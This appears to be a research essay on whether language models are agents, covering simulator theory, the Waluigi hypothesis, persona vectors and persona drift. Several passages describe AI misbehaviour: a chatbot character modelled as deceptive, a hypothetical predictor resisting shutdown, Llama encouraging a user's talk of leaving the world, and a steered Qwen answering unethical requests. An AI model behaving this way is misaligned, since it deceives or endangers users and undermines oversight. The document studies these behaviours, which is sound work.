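"Transforming Agency" concludes that language models fail its first two conditions for agency and partly fail the third. A model fails the first because it doesn't produce itself and its own activity doesn't directly affect it. It fails the second because it doesn't generate its own goals. The paper calls ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton" and a "library-that-talks".

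The ball and the thermostat also fail, since a cold room doesn't harm a thermostat. A repetition loop is a pattern in the text that does seem to maintain itself, because each repetition makes the next more likely. But the network that produces the text would work just as well if the loop ended.

These are conditions for what Barandiaran and Almendros call autonomous agency, and simpler kinds may exist. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as seven capacities that come in degrees: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. They count a sponge larva as a low-level agent because it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to attach. They also count a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when there is dust. A grain of sand adrift in a current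 is not an agent, even if it moves in a pattern similar to the larva's.

The vacuum cleaner didn't build itself or choose its goal, but people can also pursue goals they didn't choose. An estate agent can be very ingenious in selling a house her boss told her to sell. A defender of the stricter view could reply that she has her own reasons to do the job, such as paying her rent, whereas the vacuum cleaner has no stake in a clean floor. So part of the disagreement is about whether something must matter to a system for it to be an agent. That question is important for ethics, but we don't need to settle it to ask how well a system pursues an outcome.

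### A lower threshold

van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent is a system that things can be up to. It is up to a cat whether to push a glass off the table, but not whether to shed hair. What an agent does always depends on three factors: its accessible history (what it has learned and done as an individual), its adaptive repertoire (the ways it can act) and its environment. Its actions and goals then change these factors in turn.

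The ball and the thermostat don't learn from experience, so they fall below the threshold. A repetition loop has a history in its context, but it only adds more copies of the same text. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil judged that the language models of the time were not yet agents either. They thought a language model might become one in a larger design that combined an architecture by Park and colleagues with modules like Boiko and colleagues' Coscientist.

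Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil discuss the view of Symons and Abumusab, who object to thresholds altogether and prefer to study agency in dimensions and degrees. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil reply that calling a system an agent affects how we treat it, because we rely on machines but trust agents. This is a good reason to want a threshold, but it doesn't show where the threshold should be. Their verdict on language models also depends on the system's design. A program that saves notes about its past work and uses them in later tasks has at least some of the individual history they require.

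### Is sampling choosing?

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that drawing a token from several possible continuations isn't a choice, even though it can look like one, because randomness makes an outcome uncertain but doesn't give it an author. The paper's main argument is about moral responsibility. Someone who deliberately deceives another person can be blamed, while someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure normally can't. According to Keshet, a responsible agent must be able to make commitments, which requires having states that mean something to the agent itself and being able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that language models lack both.

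A thermometer helps explain the condition about meaning. If I think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, I am mistaken, but a thermometer that wrongly shows 22°C is only faulty, because the number means something to the people who read it and not to the thermometer. Keshet thinks a model's sentences are like the thermometer's number. A model may say in one conversation that people should keep promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding.

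Keshet is right that a random draw doesn't create an agent, but it doesn't rule one out either. There is no random draw at a temperature of zero. Even at a temperature of 1, the sampler will almost always pick the switch that opens the door if the network gives it 99.9% probability. The interesting question is why the network gives that switch such a high probability, which the sampler doesn't explain.

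The argument about responsibility also leaves simpler forms of agency open. We can think that a cat pushed a glass off the table on purpose without thinking that it deserves moral blame. Keshet also makes the broader claim that, because statistical correlations govern models' behaviour, models don't respond to reasons. But a model could respond to reasons even if correlations govern its behaviour, just as a person can respond to reasons even though neurons govern hers. Keshet answers a similar objection by saying that the right functional organisation wouldn't be enough to make a system's states meaningful to it. If so, it is hard to see what evidence could show that they are meaningful, in a machine or in another person.

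Keshet's claim that sampling plays no part in training is also incomplete. It is true of base training, but when developers train a model on rewards, they sample its outputs and make the successful ones more likely. The results of those outputs can influence what the model does later, although this doesn't show that the outputs mean anything to the model.

### What each definition adds to dynamics

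Convergence to a small target set is a fact about a system's states and its update rule, so it adds the least to a dynamical description. The other definitions need further information:

| Definition | Ball | Thermostat | Repetition loop | What it requires beyond dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing system | Yes | Yes, with its heater and room | Weakly | A choice of target set |
| Intentional stance, or agent against device | No | Borderline | No, unless the loop is a permitted goal | A rival mechanical explanation and a list of possible goals |
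| Change of policy when effects change | No | Only with its design process | No | Knowledge of what the system would do if its actions had different effects |
| Goal-directedness score, with varied routes | 0 | 0 if the heater may be a cooler | 0 | A decision, its alternatives and an outcome separate from the action |
| Autonomous agency | No | No | No | A system that produces itself and its own goals |
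| Threshold model | No | No | No | An individual history that shapes actions and goals |
| Morally responsible agency | No | No | No | States that mean something to the system, and actions it regards as its own |

The policy-change definition and the goal-directedness score are best suited to experiments, because both concern what happens when the same behaviour stops producing the same result. Testing this requires more than one rollout. With a language model in the standard setup, an experimenter can restore the same context, change only what an action does or what the text says it does, and run the model again. Animal trials are hard to repeat exactly because the animal remembers the first attempt.

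## What does simulator theory say about agency?

Before scoring a language model for goal-directedness, a researcher has to decide whether to score the network, a character in its text or the wider system. In "Simulators", janus argued that researchers studying base models should look for goal-directedness in the characters. The essay calls the trained predictor a simulator, and the characters and other processes that unfold in its text simulacra (singular "simulacrum"). Critics have mostly disputed how literally to take the word "simulator".

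### From log loss to a law of text

Janus argues that log loss pushes a network towards the rule by which its training text continues, because it rewards the network for matching the frequencies in that text. Autoregressive sampling then applies the learned rule repeatedly. It can start from contexts that nobody has written, because the network has learned how text continues in general.

Janus compares a language model to the laws of physics, which govern both things that have goals, such as a woman walking to the station, and things that don't, such as a falling rock. When a student fails an exam, we don't blame the laws of physics, because other students obey the same laws and pass. Janus thinks we should likewise attribute a language model's wrong answer to the character the prompt called up, since another prompt might call up a character who knows the answer.

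Simulator theory also attributes agency to simulacra rather than to the network. When a base model continues the story about the used car, nothing in the network favours the seller or the buyer. The model could just as easily produce a phone call that ends the negotiation. Some simulacra, such as a storm in a story, aren't agents.

MacDermott and colleagues' goal-directedness score can quantify this claim. In a hypothetical test, each context describes two switches, one that opens a door and one that shuts it. The character wants the door open in half the trials and shut in the other half. The model picks the switch that does what the character wants 90% of the time.

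| Goal | Trials counted | How often the choice serves the goal | Score in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Character wants it open | 90% | 0.37 |
| Shut the door | Character wants it shut | 90% | 0.37 |
| Open the door | All | 50% | 0 |
| Do what suits the character | All | 90% | 0.37 |

Each character pursues a goal, while the network has no overall preference about the door, as janus's theory predicts. But the last row is also consistent with the network being an agent whose goal is to play every part well.

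The comparison with physics is imperfect, as janus acknowledged. A real student's knowledge of capital cities is in her brain, not in the laws of physics, but a simulated student's is mostly in the network, because a prompt that only introduces her doesn't contain it. Much of a character's thinking therefore happens in the network, which makes the network harder to treat as a neutral background.

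### The prediction orthogonality thesis

In AI safety, the orthogonality thesis is the idea that an agent could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any goal. Janus extends this to predictors with the prediction orthogonality thesis, the idea that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to a limit set by the model's own power. Janus reasons that a predictor can predict agents without sharing their goals, just as it can predict the weather.

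A better predictor also needn't produce better agents. As a model gets better at predicting a weak chess player, it loses games in ways more like that player's.

The thesis is about what a model can do, not how often it will do it. A model that portrayed a competent villain once in a million texts would be consistent with the thesis. Janus also says the thesis applies only if training has produced a network that follows the prediction objective, rather than one with some other aim that happened to score well.

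### An agent that wants to predict

Janus reports a remark by the essayist Gwern that anyone who uses GPT for long enough starts to think of it as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus finds this as unnatural as describing physics as an agent that cares only about moving the universe along correctly. The idea also has consequences that we can check. If a network valued accurate prediction for its own sake, we should expect it to:

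- make text easier to predict whenever it gets the chance
- try to become better at predicting
- resist being shut down, since a model that isn't running predicts nothing

Janus expects none of these from GPT, because pretraining never scores rollouts. Under teacher forcing, no later context depends on the network's probabilities.

Suppose, as before, that "fell" follows "Rain" 70% of the time and "stopped" follows it 30% of the time, and that texts in which the rain stopped are much easier to continue. A network that steered toward easy text might give "stopped" a probability of 0.9. In a rollout, most of its texts would then be easier to continue. But in training, the next context comes from the real text, where "fell" still follows "Rain" 70% of the time. The average loss on this token rises from 0.88 bits to 2.37, and no later reduction in loss makes up for it, so training pushes the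 network away from steering the text.

Repetition loops are most common at low temperatures, where the sampler boosts the tokens that the network already rates as most likely. The loops are therefore weak evidence that models seek easy text, even though a sentence that has already appeared fifty times is very easy to predict. A network that sought easy text would favour it in the probabilities themselves, so the bias should also appear at a temperature of 1.

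The argument shows only that pretraining doesn't reward these behaviours, and a network could acquire tendencies that training never rewarded. Janus replies that if a network did form preferences about the results of its outputs, there is no particular reason to think it would prefer accurate prediction. The premise also fails for models trained on the results of their own rollouts.

One commenter on the essay pointed out that even pretraining partly optimizes for predictions beyond the next token. When the network processes "fell", it can compute something that is useless for predicting "all" but helps it predict "night" one token later. Training rewards this preparation because later predictions use earlier internal results, but it doesn't reward attempts to change the text, which stays the same whatever the network predicts.

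### Inferring an author

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested a similar idea on a small scale. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. He generated 10,000 articles, each with ten propositions and a single author, with the three types equally likely. He then trained a small network on the articles without author labels.

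When he sampled from the network, 31% of its articles were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and the other 36% only with an O-type author. A simple classifier could also identify the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy.

If each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, nobody could do much better than that. In one article out of 16, an O-type author picks five propositions in a row from the same set and so looks just like an A-type or B-type author. Even a perfect reader would therefore misjudge 1/3 × 1/16 of the articles, or about 2%.

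Andreas then set the network's starting state to the average state for A-type articles. The network produced A-type text 89% of the time, so the information about the author influences what it writes.

He concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. This seems a little hasty, because a novelist's characters also contradict one another, and she is an agent. The contradictions show that the network doesn't hold the beliefs in its articles, but they don't rule out some other kind of goal.

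Andreas claims that real language models sometimes infer partial representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect the text the models generate. In one of his examples, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. A single number inside the network predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable, and fixing that number high or low controlled whether generated reviews were positive or negative. This is good evidence about a very simple intention, but expressing an opinion of a product is much simpler than having a plan.

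### Role-play

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies janus's idea to chatbots. It suggests thinking of a chatbot as role-playing the helpful assistant that its opening text describes, which lets people use words like "believes" about the assistant without taking them literally. Unlike an actor, who usually knows his part in advance, a language model doesn't commit to one character. The paper describes the model as maintaining a superposition of simulacra, which here means a probability distribution over the characters who fit the text so far.

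If $x$ is the context, $y$ the next token and $s$ a character, we can write this as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, s).$$

For example, a text about science might be equally likely to come from Sarah, who likes it, or Bob, who doesn't. If the next word is "wonderful" with probability 0.6 for Sarah and 0.1 for Bob, the model should give it 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If the sampler draws "wonderful", the probability that Sarah is speaking rises to 0.30/0.35, or 86%. A random draw can therefore largely determine who the character is. Later draws can shift the probabilities again, and according to the Waluigi hypothesis, they can even shift them towards the character's opposite.

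Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. The user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. If the user regenerates the reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The result is informative because a network could in principle work out the same object from the same text every time.

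As they note, a chatbot can avoid this by writing down the object in a monologue hidden from the user. Reasoning models already write such text. If the surrounding program keeps that text in the context, the model can commit to an object, and presumably to a plan, before it replies.

Shanahan and colleagues say that a character can role-play having full agency, but that the simulator has no agency, "not even in a degraded sense". They present this claim as part of their framework and don't test it. They also concede that the difference between role-playing an agent and being one starts to look moot when a chatbot can send emails. For example, if a chatbot playing a swindler empties a real bank account, the victim still loses the money.

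### Is predicting harder than imitating?

The best-known objection to the word "simulator" comes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), which argues that predicting a text can be much harder than producing it.

One of his examples is a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". Whoever wrote the page could choose two primes and multiply them. A model reads the product first, so it has to factor 8633 to predict what comes next. With primes that are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to do this. A page might similarly list hashes, each followed by the original text. A hash is a scrambled code that a program computes from a piece of text. Computing a good hash takes an instant, but recovering the text from it is practically impossible.

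Yudkowsky makes a similar point about human error. An actress who plays you accurately enough to make your mistakes has to know which mistakes you would make, but she needn't be prone to them herself. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks ended up thinking like humans.

A commenter objected that the post's argument is about the training task, while its title makes a claim about the networks. In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed a fairly modest reading, that training on this task, like training on chess, doesn't guarantee that a system will be only as competent as a human. Janus could accept this, because under the prediction orthogonality thesis, characters are limited by the model's power and not by human ability.

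Yudkowsky's examples count against the idea that a network is no more capable than its characters. Working out who is writing may take more intelligence than any of the possible writers has. But factoring a number doesn't require wanting anything, so greater ability alone isn't evidence of agency. Comparing the network to an actress is slightly misleading, because an actress has aims of her own.

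### Does the network step a process forward?

In a later review of janus's essay, Oliver Habryka argued that its main thesis was wrong. He takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by learning how it changes from one moment to the next, then applying that rule until it reaches the moment of interest, as a program that computes a planet's orbit does. He doubts that GPT-4 works this way. He thinks much of its work is ordinary problem-solving, like that of a film actor who solves a problem himself and then works out how his character might have solved it.

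Habryka also uses the hash example. The person who wrote the page had the original text first and then put the hash before it, so simulating her writing from left to right wouldn't reveal the text. That is true, but GPT-4 can't recover the text either, so we can't learn from this example how GPT-4 works. Yudkowsky's example of a rap battle is more helpful. A person might spend an hour on the verses, but the network has to predict each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it can hardly be simulating the whole hour.

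Defenders of the essay replied that Habryka had misunderstood the claim. In their reading, the text moves forward in time, one token per step, and the network is the rule that determines each step. They think janus makes almost no claim about how the network computes that step.

Habryka answered that almost any system with a loop would then count as a simulator, and asked what the description predicts. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also steps through possible games move by move. One defender replied that you can't give AlphaZero the first twenty moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in his style. AlphaZero learned to make strong moves, and its training removed the variation that a language model has to preserve. The defender granted that the simulator framing is no more accurate than thinking directly about next-token prediction, though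 it can help people come up with ideas, such as better prompts.

This is a reasonable defence of the essay's usefulness, but it largely concedes Habryka's point. The contrast with AlphaZero follows from the training data and the loss, and calling the model a simulator doesn't add to it.

### Defining simulation

Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, proposes an exact definition, called causal abstractive simulation. It involves an observer, who has a causal model $M_O$ of the thing to be simulated and a mapping $\tau_O$ that translates the language model's outputs into outcomes. The language model $M_L$ simulates the thing for that observer if

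$$M_O(\mathrm{Pr}_O) = \tau_O(M_L(\mathrm{Pr}_L)).$$

The left side is the distribution of outcomes the observer expects from the real thing, and the right side is the distribution of the model's translated outputs. $\mathrm{Pr}_O$ and $\mathrm{Pr}_L$ are the probabilities of the starting conditions, including the prompts. An approximate version allows a small difference between the two sides.

Simmons applies this to a fair coin. In one example, the network gives "Heads" a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" 0.49. If the sampler draws from these probabilities, the distribution is off by about 0.01. Greedy decoding always gives "Heads", so its distribution is off by 0.5. The same network therefore simulates a fair coin with one sampler but not with another. This is a good reason to apply the word "simulator" to the network and sampler together, as Shanahan and colleagues do, whereas janus applies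 it to the trained model.

The observer matters too. If a model answers "H" or "T", it fails for someone whose mapping includes only the full words.

Simmons illustrates the definition but doesn't argue for it, and leaves aside interventions such as placing the coin heads up. Without interventions, the coin test only compares overall frequencies. If the observer uses two prompts equally often, a model could pass without behaving like a tossed coin, by always answering "Heads" to one prompt and "Tails" to the other.

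Interventions would be essential for simulating an agent. A simulated woman walking to the station should take another street when the text says the one on her route is closed. If she also changed her route whenever her actions had different effects, she would meet Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent, at least within the story.

### Belief states inside the network

Other researchers have looked for simulation-like structure inside networks. In Andreas's encyclopedia, the hidden fact was the author's type, which stayed the same throughout an article. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) considers sources whose hidden state can change with every token.

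A simple example produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. Someone who joins partway through doesn't know which of the three positions comes next. Her belief state is a list $\eta$ of the probabilities of the three positions. When she sees a token $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new list:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}.$$

The table $T^{(x)}$ contains the probability of producing $x$ while moving from each position to each other position. The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

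If the first two digits she sees are 01, she knows that the random digit is next. If they are 10, either of them could be the random one. The next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either pair, but the digit after that is certain to be 0 if she saw 01 and has only a 25% chance of being 0 if she saw 10. A predictor that tracked only the probabilities for the next digit would miss this difference and make worse predictions one step later.

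Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two other sources and looked for belief states in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. One source, Mess3, has three hidden states, so each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the possible points form a fractal. A linear map from the 64 numbers in the final layer reproduced this fractal. The fractal disappeared when the researchers shuffled which belief state went with which text.

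*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that in Mess3 the belief states and next-token probabilities are linearly equivalent. A network that represented only its next-token predictions would therefore produce the fractal too, so the fractal doesn't show that a network represents anything more.

The other source, RRXOR, is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations of these states matched the distances between the belief states with an $R^2$ of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. For the distances between next-token predictions, the $R^2$ was only 0.31. So the network had kept information that was not needed to predict the next token. Shai and colleagues didn't test whether the network used this information to update its beliefs.

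Balcells and colleagues extended the work to six open language models, the largest with nine billion parameters. They prompted the models with long sequences of letters from 40 artificial sources, 30 of which they had designed. They could read the belief states from the models' internal activations, with the best fits ranging from 0.83 to 0.99. When they replaced part of a model's activations with values for the correct belief state, its predictions remained about as good. Values for an unrelated belief state made the predictions much worse, which suggests that the models use this information. The researchers had chosen sources that the models could predict well, and some results were weaker for the smallest model.

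These findings support the idea that a network can track the hidden state of whatever produces its text. But they also support Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and generating. RRXOR has five hidden states, and a program that simulated it in Habryka's sense would be in one of them at a time. The network instead represents an observer's uncertainty about which state RRXOR is in, and this takes 36 belief states.

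Generalizing from these sources to people is a big step. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that success with an artificial language doesn't show that models track belief states in a natural one. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a network could represent it only in compressed form.

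*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to several agents who exchange information, and argues that each agent's belief state is a component of the belief state of the whole. If this also holds for stories, researchers might be able to find separate representations of what the seller and the buyer believe. Finding them wouldn't show that the seller or the buyer is an agent, since a source that produces 0, 1 and a random digit also has a hidden state.

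### Which version is right?

Some people who call GPT a simulator mean only that text develops step by step under a rule that the network provides. This is true of every autoregressive model, and even of Shannon's procedure for generating text with a book, so we can't learn anything about agency from it. The formula for a superposition of characters is also trivial unless we say what counts as a character, because we can write any distribution as a mixture in many ways, including as a single "character" that is the model itself.

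Simulator theory is almost certainly false if it means that the network generally predicts text by running a copy of the writer's mind forward in time. The network does too little computation per token for that, and the defenders of janus's essay don't believe it does this.

The testable version of simulator theory is that a base model infers what sort of writer or process produced the context, uses this to continue the text, and has no goal of its own that persists across characters. The evidence that models make such inferences is fairly good for small networks and artificial sources, but weaker for the beliefs and plans of realistic characters. The claim that the network has no such goal rests mainly on the argument about training incentives. One commenter on janus's essay preferred to say that GPT "currently produces simulations", because calling it a simulator suggests that it will always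 behave like one, even in situations unlike its training text.

An experimenter can use the two switches to check for a persistent goal. If half the characters want the door open and half want it shut, but the model opens it in 60% of all trials, the score for "open the door" is 0.02 instead of zero. Such a small bias might only reflect stories in which people open doors more often than they shut them. The evidence for a goal would be stronger if the model kept favouring the same result when the experimenter changed which switch produced it, replaced the door with something unfamiliar, and gave the characters new reasons to want the opposite.

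## Do simulated characters stay the same over a long text?

A character that changes every few lines is at best a series of very brief agents, because an aim that lasts for one sentence can't guide a series of actions. The seller in the story about the used car, for example, has to still want a high price in his eightieth line. If he forgets the price, or turns into a narrator who explains how haggling works, nobody in the text is pursuing his aim any more.

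Only the text carries over from one step to the next, so the network has to infer again at every token who is speaking and what they want. How long a character stays the same depends on how stable this inference is as the text grows, and the model itself generates much of that text.

### Characters as hypotheses

We can treat each character who might be speaking as a hypothesis and the text so far as evidence. Suppose a chatbot is either honest ($H$) or a deceptive character who usually behaves well ($D$). If each turn $x_i$ depends only on the character, Bayes' rule gives the odds after $n$ turns:

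$$\frac{P(D \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)}{P(H \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid D)}{P(x_i \mid H)}.$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance at the start that the character is the deceptive one. The deceptive character slips, by doing something openly harmful, in 5% of his turns. The honest character slips in 0.1% of his, perhaps by misjudging a request. Each turn without a slip then multiplies the odds of deception by 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, and each slip multiplies them by 0.05/0.001, or 50.

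| Text so far | Chance that the character is deceptive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| 50 clean turns | 0.08% |
| 50 clean turns, then one slip | 4% |
| 50 clean turns, then two slips | 67% |
| 50 clean turns, one slip, then 78 clean turns | 0.08% |

One slip outweighs the evidence from many clean turns, but after 50 clean turns, a slip is still much more likely to be an honest character's mistake than a sign of deception. This result depends on the honest character slipping one time in 1,000. If an honest character never slipped, the ratio for a slip would be infinite, so a single slip would prove deception regardless of the number of clean turns.

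*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) calls this kind of updating *belief dynamics*. If every example in the context favours one hypothesis by the same factor, that hypothesis's probability follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero for a while, climbs quickly and then levels off. The paper reports such curves in language models, which would explain why their behaviour can change suddenly even though the evidence builds up steadily.

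### The Waluigi hypothesis

In March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued that a well-behaved character tends to collapse into its opposite. Nardo called the two Luigi and Waluigi, after a hero of Nintendo's video games and his rival.

Nardo gave three reasons to think that describing a Luigi makes a Waluigi easier to elicit. Texts that state a rule often go on to show someone breaking it. Describing a character takes a lot of information, but reversing one of his values afterwards takes very little more. And in fiction, a hero usually comes with a villain who has the opposite traits. So if a prompt describes a chatbot as hating croissants, the model may assign some probability to the chatbot secretly loving them.

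The second part of the hypothesis is that Waluigis are attractors and that a long enough conversation will end in one. Nardo reasoned that a polite person is always polite, while a rude person is sometimes polite. One rude reply therefore rules out the polite character for good, but polite replies never rule out the rude one. The argument assumes that the text never returns to the polite character, as in the two-state chain where "off track" is an absorbing set.

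The conclusion doesn't follow even if we assume that a Luigi never acts out of character. One reader gave a counterexample in which Luigi always writes A, Waluigi writes A or B with equal probability, and each is equally likely at the start. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so a B becomes less likely to come next. The probability that a B has appeared approaches 1/2 as the text gets longer but never exceeds it, because a perfect predictor's rollouts have the same distribution as the text it learned from, and half of those texts come from Luigi.

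The original claim would hold for a model that forgets. Another reader supposed that the model sees only the last ten tokens, and that Waluigi writes B forever once he has written it. After ten As in a row, the probability of Waluigi is 1/1,025, and it can't fall any lower because the model can't see earlier tokens. The chance of a B at each step is therefore at least 1/2,050, so a B eventually appears, and the model never writes A again. With a window of 100 tokens, the same minimum is below one in $10^{30}$, so the first B could take a very long time to appear.

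Nardo accepted the point about windows and said that the transitions weren't inevitable, because the Waluigis were only approximately absorbing and a text could also end up somewhere else, such as in a repetition loop.

Nardo's main observation was that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had turned rude in several published conversations and never turned polite again. But people were sharing the conversations that went wrong, so these are a poor sample for estimating how often the chatbot recovers. One commenter got ChatGPT to give a harmful reply and found that it behaved well again on the next request, though this was an informal test too. Others mentioned that gruff heroes with hearts of gold are common in fiction, so a good character can also behave rudely.

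### Wrong answers in the context

In 2023, Robert Huben used GPT-3.5, a post-trained model from OpenAI, to test a related idea: whether a model treats its earlier wrong answers as evidence that it's playing someone who gets things wrong. In an incorrectness cascade, one wrong answer would lead to another until the model gave only wrong answers.

Huben registered the design in advance. The model had to complete sentences such as "Apples are (red/blue)" with one of the two words. Each question followed zero to ten others in the context, all with wrong answers. Huben used ten versions of the instructions and collected 10,650 responses.

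| Instruction | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Seven versions, including no extra instruction, "always answer correctly" and claims of high intelligence | Little change up to two earlier wrong answers, then a steady rise to about 70% at ten |
| Be consistent with earlier answers | Above 90% from four earlier wrong answers onward |
| Choose to be a Luigi, who is always right, or a Waluigi, who is always wrong | Above 90% from four onward |
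| Always answer incorrectly | Above 95% throughout |

For the seven versions, roughly 10% of answers were wrong after three earlier wrong answers and 70% after ten, so each wrong answer multiplied the odds of another by about 1.5 on average. This is much weaker evidence than a slip in the example above, where the factor was 50. Nardo had also suggested that absurd flattery backfires, because people described as geniuses in fiction often make stupid mistakes. Huben found no sign that the effect of wrong answers grew as the claimed IQ rose from 100 to 1,000.

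Huben had first reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The original write-up, *Research Report*, found a small effect or none, with accuracy in one case falling only from 100% to 86%. *i was wrong simulator theory is real* explains that Huben then found a bug. Chat models receive a conversation as messages labelled by role, and the program had labelled the earlier wrong answers "system", the role for the developer's instructions, instead of "assistant".

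The bug was useful because it showed that the same wrong answers had much more influence when the assistant appeared to have given them. We'd expect this if the model uses the answers as evidence about the assistant. An earlier test by Huben also fits this explanation. GPT-4 read up to 1,024 false sums such as "1+3=7", all in the user's message, and then completed another. It never got more than 38 out of 100 wrong. But the two tests differ in other ways, and a developer message containing a wrong answer is strange enough to affect a model for other reasons.

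Huben, rather than the model, wrote the wrong answers in the context, so these results don't show a cascade. With no wrong answers in the context, GPT-3.5 almost never gave one under the seven ordinary instructions, and even after two wrong answers it did so less than about 10% of the time. The chance that it would start with three wrong answers in a row is therefore at most about one in 1,000. A right answer would nearly always follow a single wrong one, and Huben didn't test contexts that mix the two. Huben suggested that right answers might be a stable equilibrium that the model returns to after a small disturbance. Testing this would require keeping the model's own answers in the context as it answers more questions.

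The title of Huben's post is too strong, as Huben agreed in the comments. A model that only continues patterns would also give more wrong answers after a list of wrong answers. To tell the two explanations apart, we need a case where they predict different results, and the mislabelled roles are probably the closest these experiments come to that.

### Mapping safe and unsafe text

Huben also proposed a wider research programme, which would classify a context as safe if the model is likely to continue it safely and as unsafe otherwise. Researchers could then ask whether texts drift between the safe and unsafe regions, whether they stay in the unsafe region after entering it, and which added words move them from one to the other. In a safe model, the safe region would be stable and the unsafe one unstable.

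The answers matter for any plan with many steps. Suppose a harmful plan has 100 steps and a model carries out such a step 1% of the time. If every step is an independent draw, the chance of completing the plan is $0.01^{100}$, or one in $10^{200}$. If instead one run in a hundred is in an unsafe state from start to finish and carries out every step, the chance is one in a hundred. Tests of single replies can't distinguish these cases, because the average rate is the same in both.

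Drawing a map like this from text alone takes a lot of compute, because estimating how the model would continue each context requires many rollouts. Being able to read the current character from the network's activations would help.

### Directions for characters

The hidden state at each token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to traits. They can then measure how far a hidden state lies along a direction, or move it further along and see how the text changes.

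In 2025, Chen and colleagues found such directions, called persona vectors, for traits including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, 2026) reports that pushing a model along a persona vector produces the trait. Instructions, examples in the context and further training all move a model along the same vectors, so prompting and training may change a character partly through the same internal mechanism.

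In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open post-trained models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, and averaged the hidden states for each role. The main way the roles differed was nearly the same in all three models. Reviewers, analysts and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and tricksters were at the other. The models' default assistant was near the analysts' end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to the default assistant.

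Steering a model away from its assistant persona made it more likely to adopt the character in its instructions. Qwen 3 32B normally named the company that built it when it was told to act as an economist and asked where it came from. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style.

This doesn't fit well with the idea that the assistant has a single hidden opposite. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Leaving the assistant's region makes harmful characters easier to reach, but also many harmless ones. The correlation between distance from the assistant and harmful answers was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

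### Drift in long conversations

Persona drift occurs when a model gradually moves away from the character it started with. Ko and Geiping report that in a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-70B drifted noticeably within eight rounds of talking to itself. Li and colleagues suspected that the network's attention to its opening instructions weakens as the conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes later studies in which models also followed instructions less well over time, and one in which they reverted to their default way of responding.

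In that last kind of drift, the character moves towards the assistant. For example, a model asked to play a pirate may turn back into a polite helper. If the helper counts as the Luigi, we would expect the opposite under the Waluigi hypothesis.

Lu and colleagues studied how far models drift from the assistant character during a conversation. Three other models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed near the assistant's usual position when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. In one conversation, a simulated user spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama eventually encouraged the idea.

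The user's latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than where the model was before. If so, much of the model's apparent drift away from the assistant comes from changes in what users write rather than from the model's own momentum. These two causes are hard to separate completely, because a message late in a therapy conversation also reflects everything that came before it.

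In one of their examples, they told Qwen to play a broker who arranges insider trading, and it began to answer unethical requests. Ordinary requests for explanations then moved it back along the axis into the assistant's range. There it refused to help with a fake passport in half of the rollouts, whereas it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions. The recovery was only partial, but it shows that the bad character was not an absorbing set in this case.

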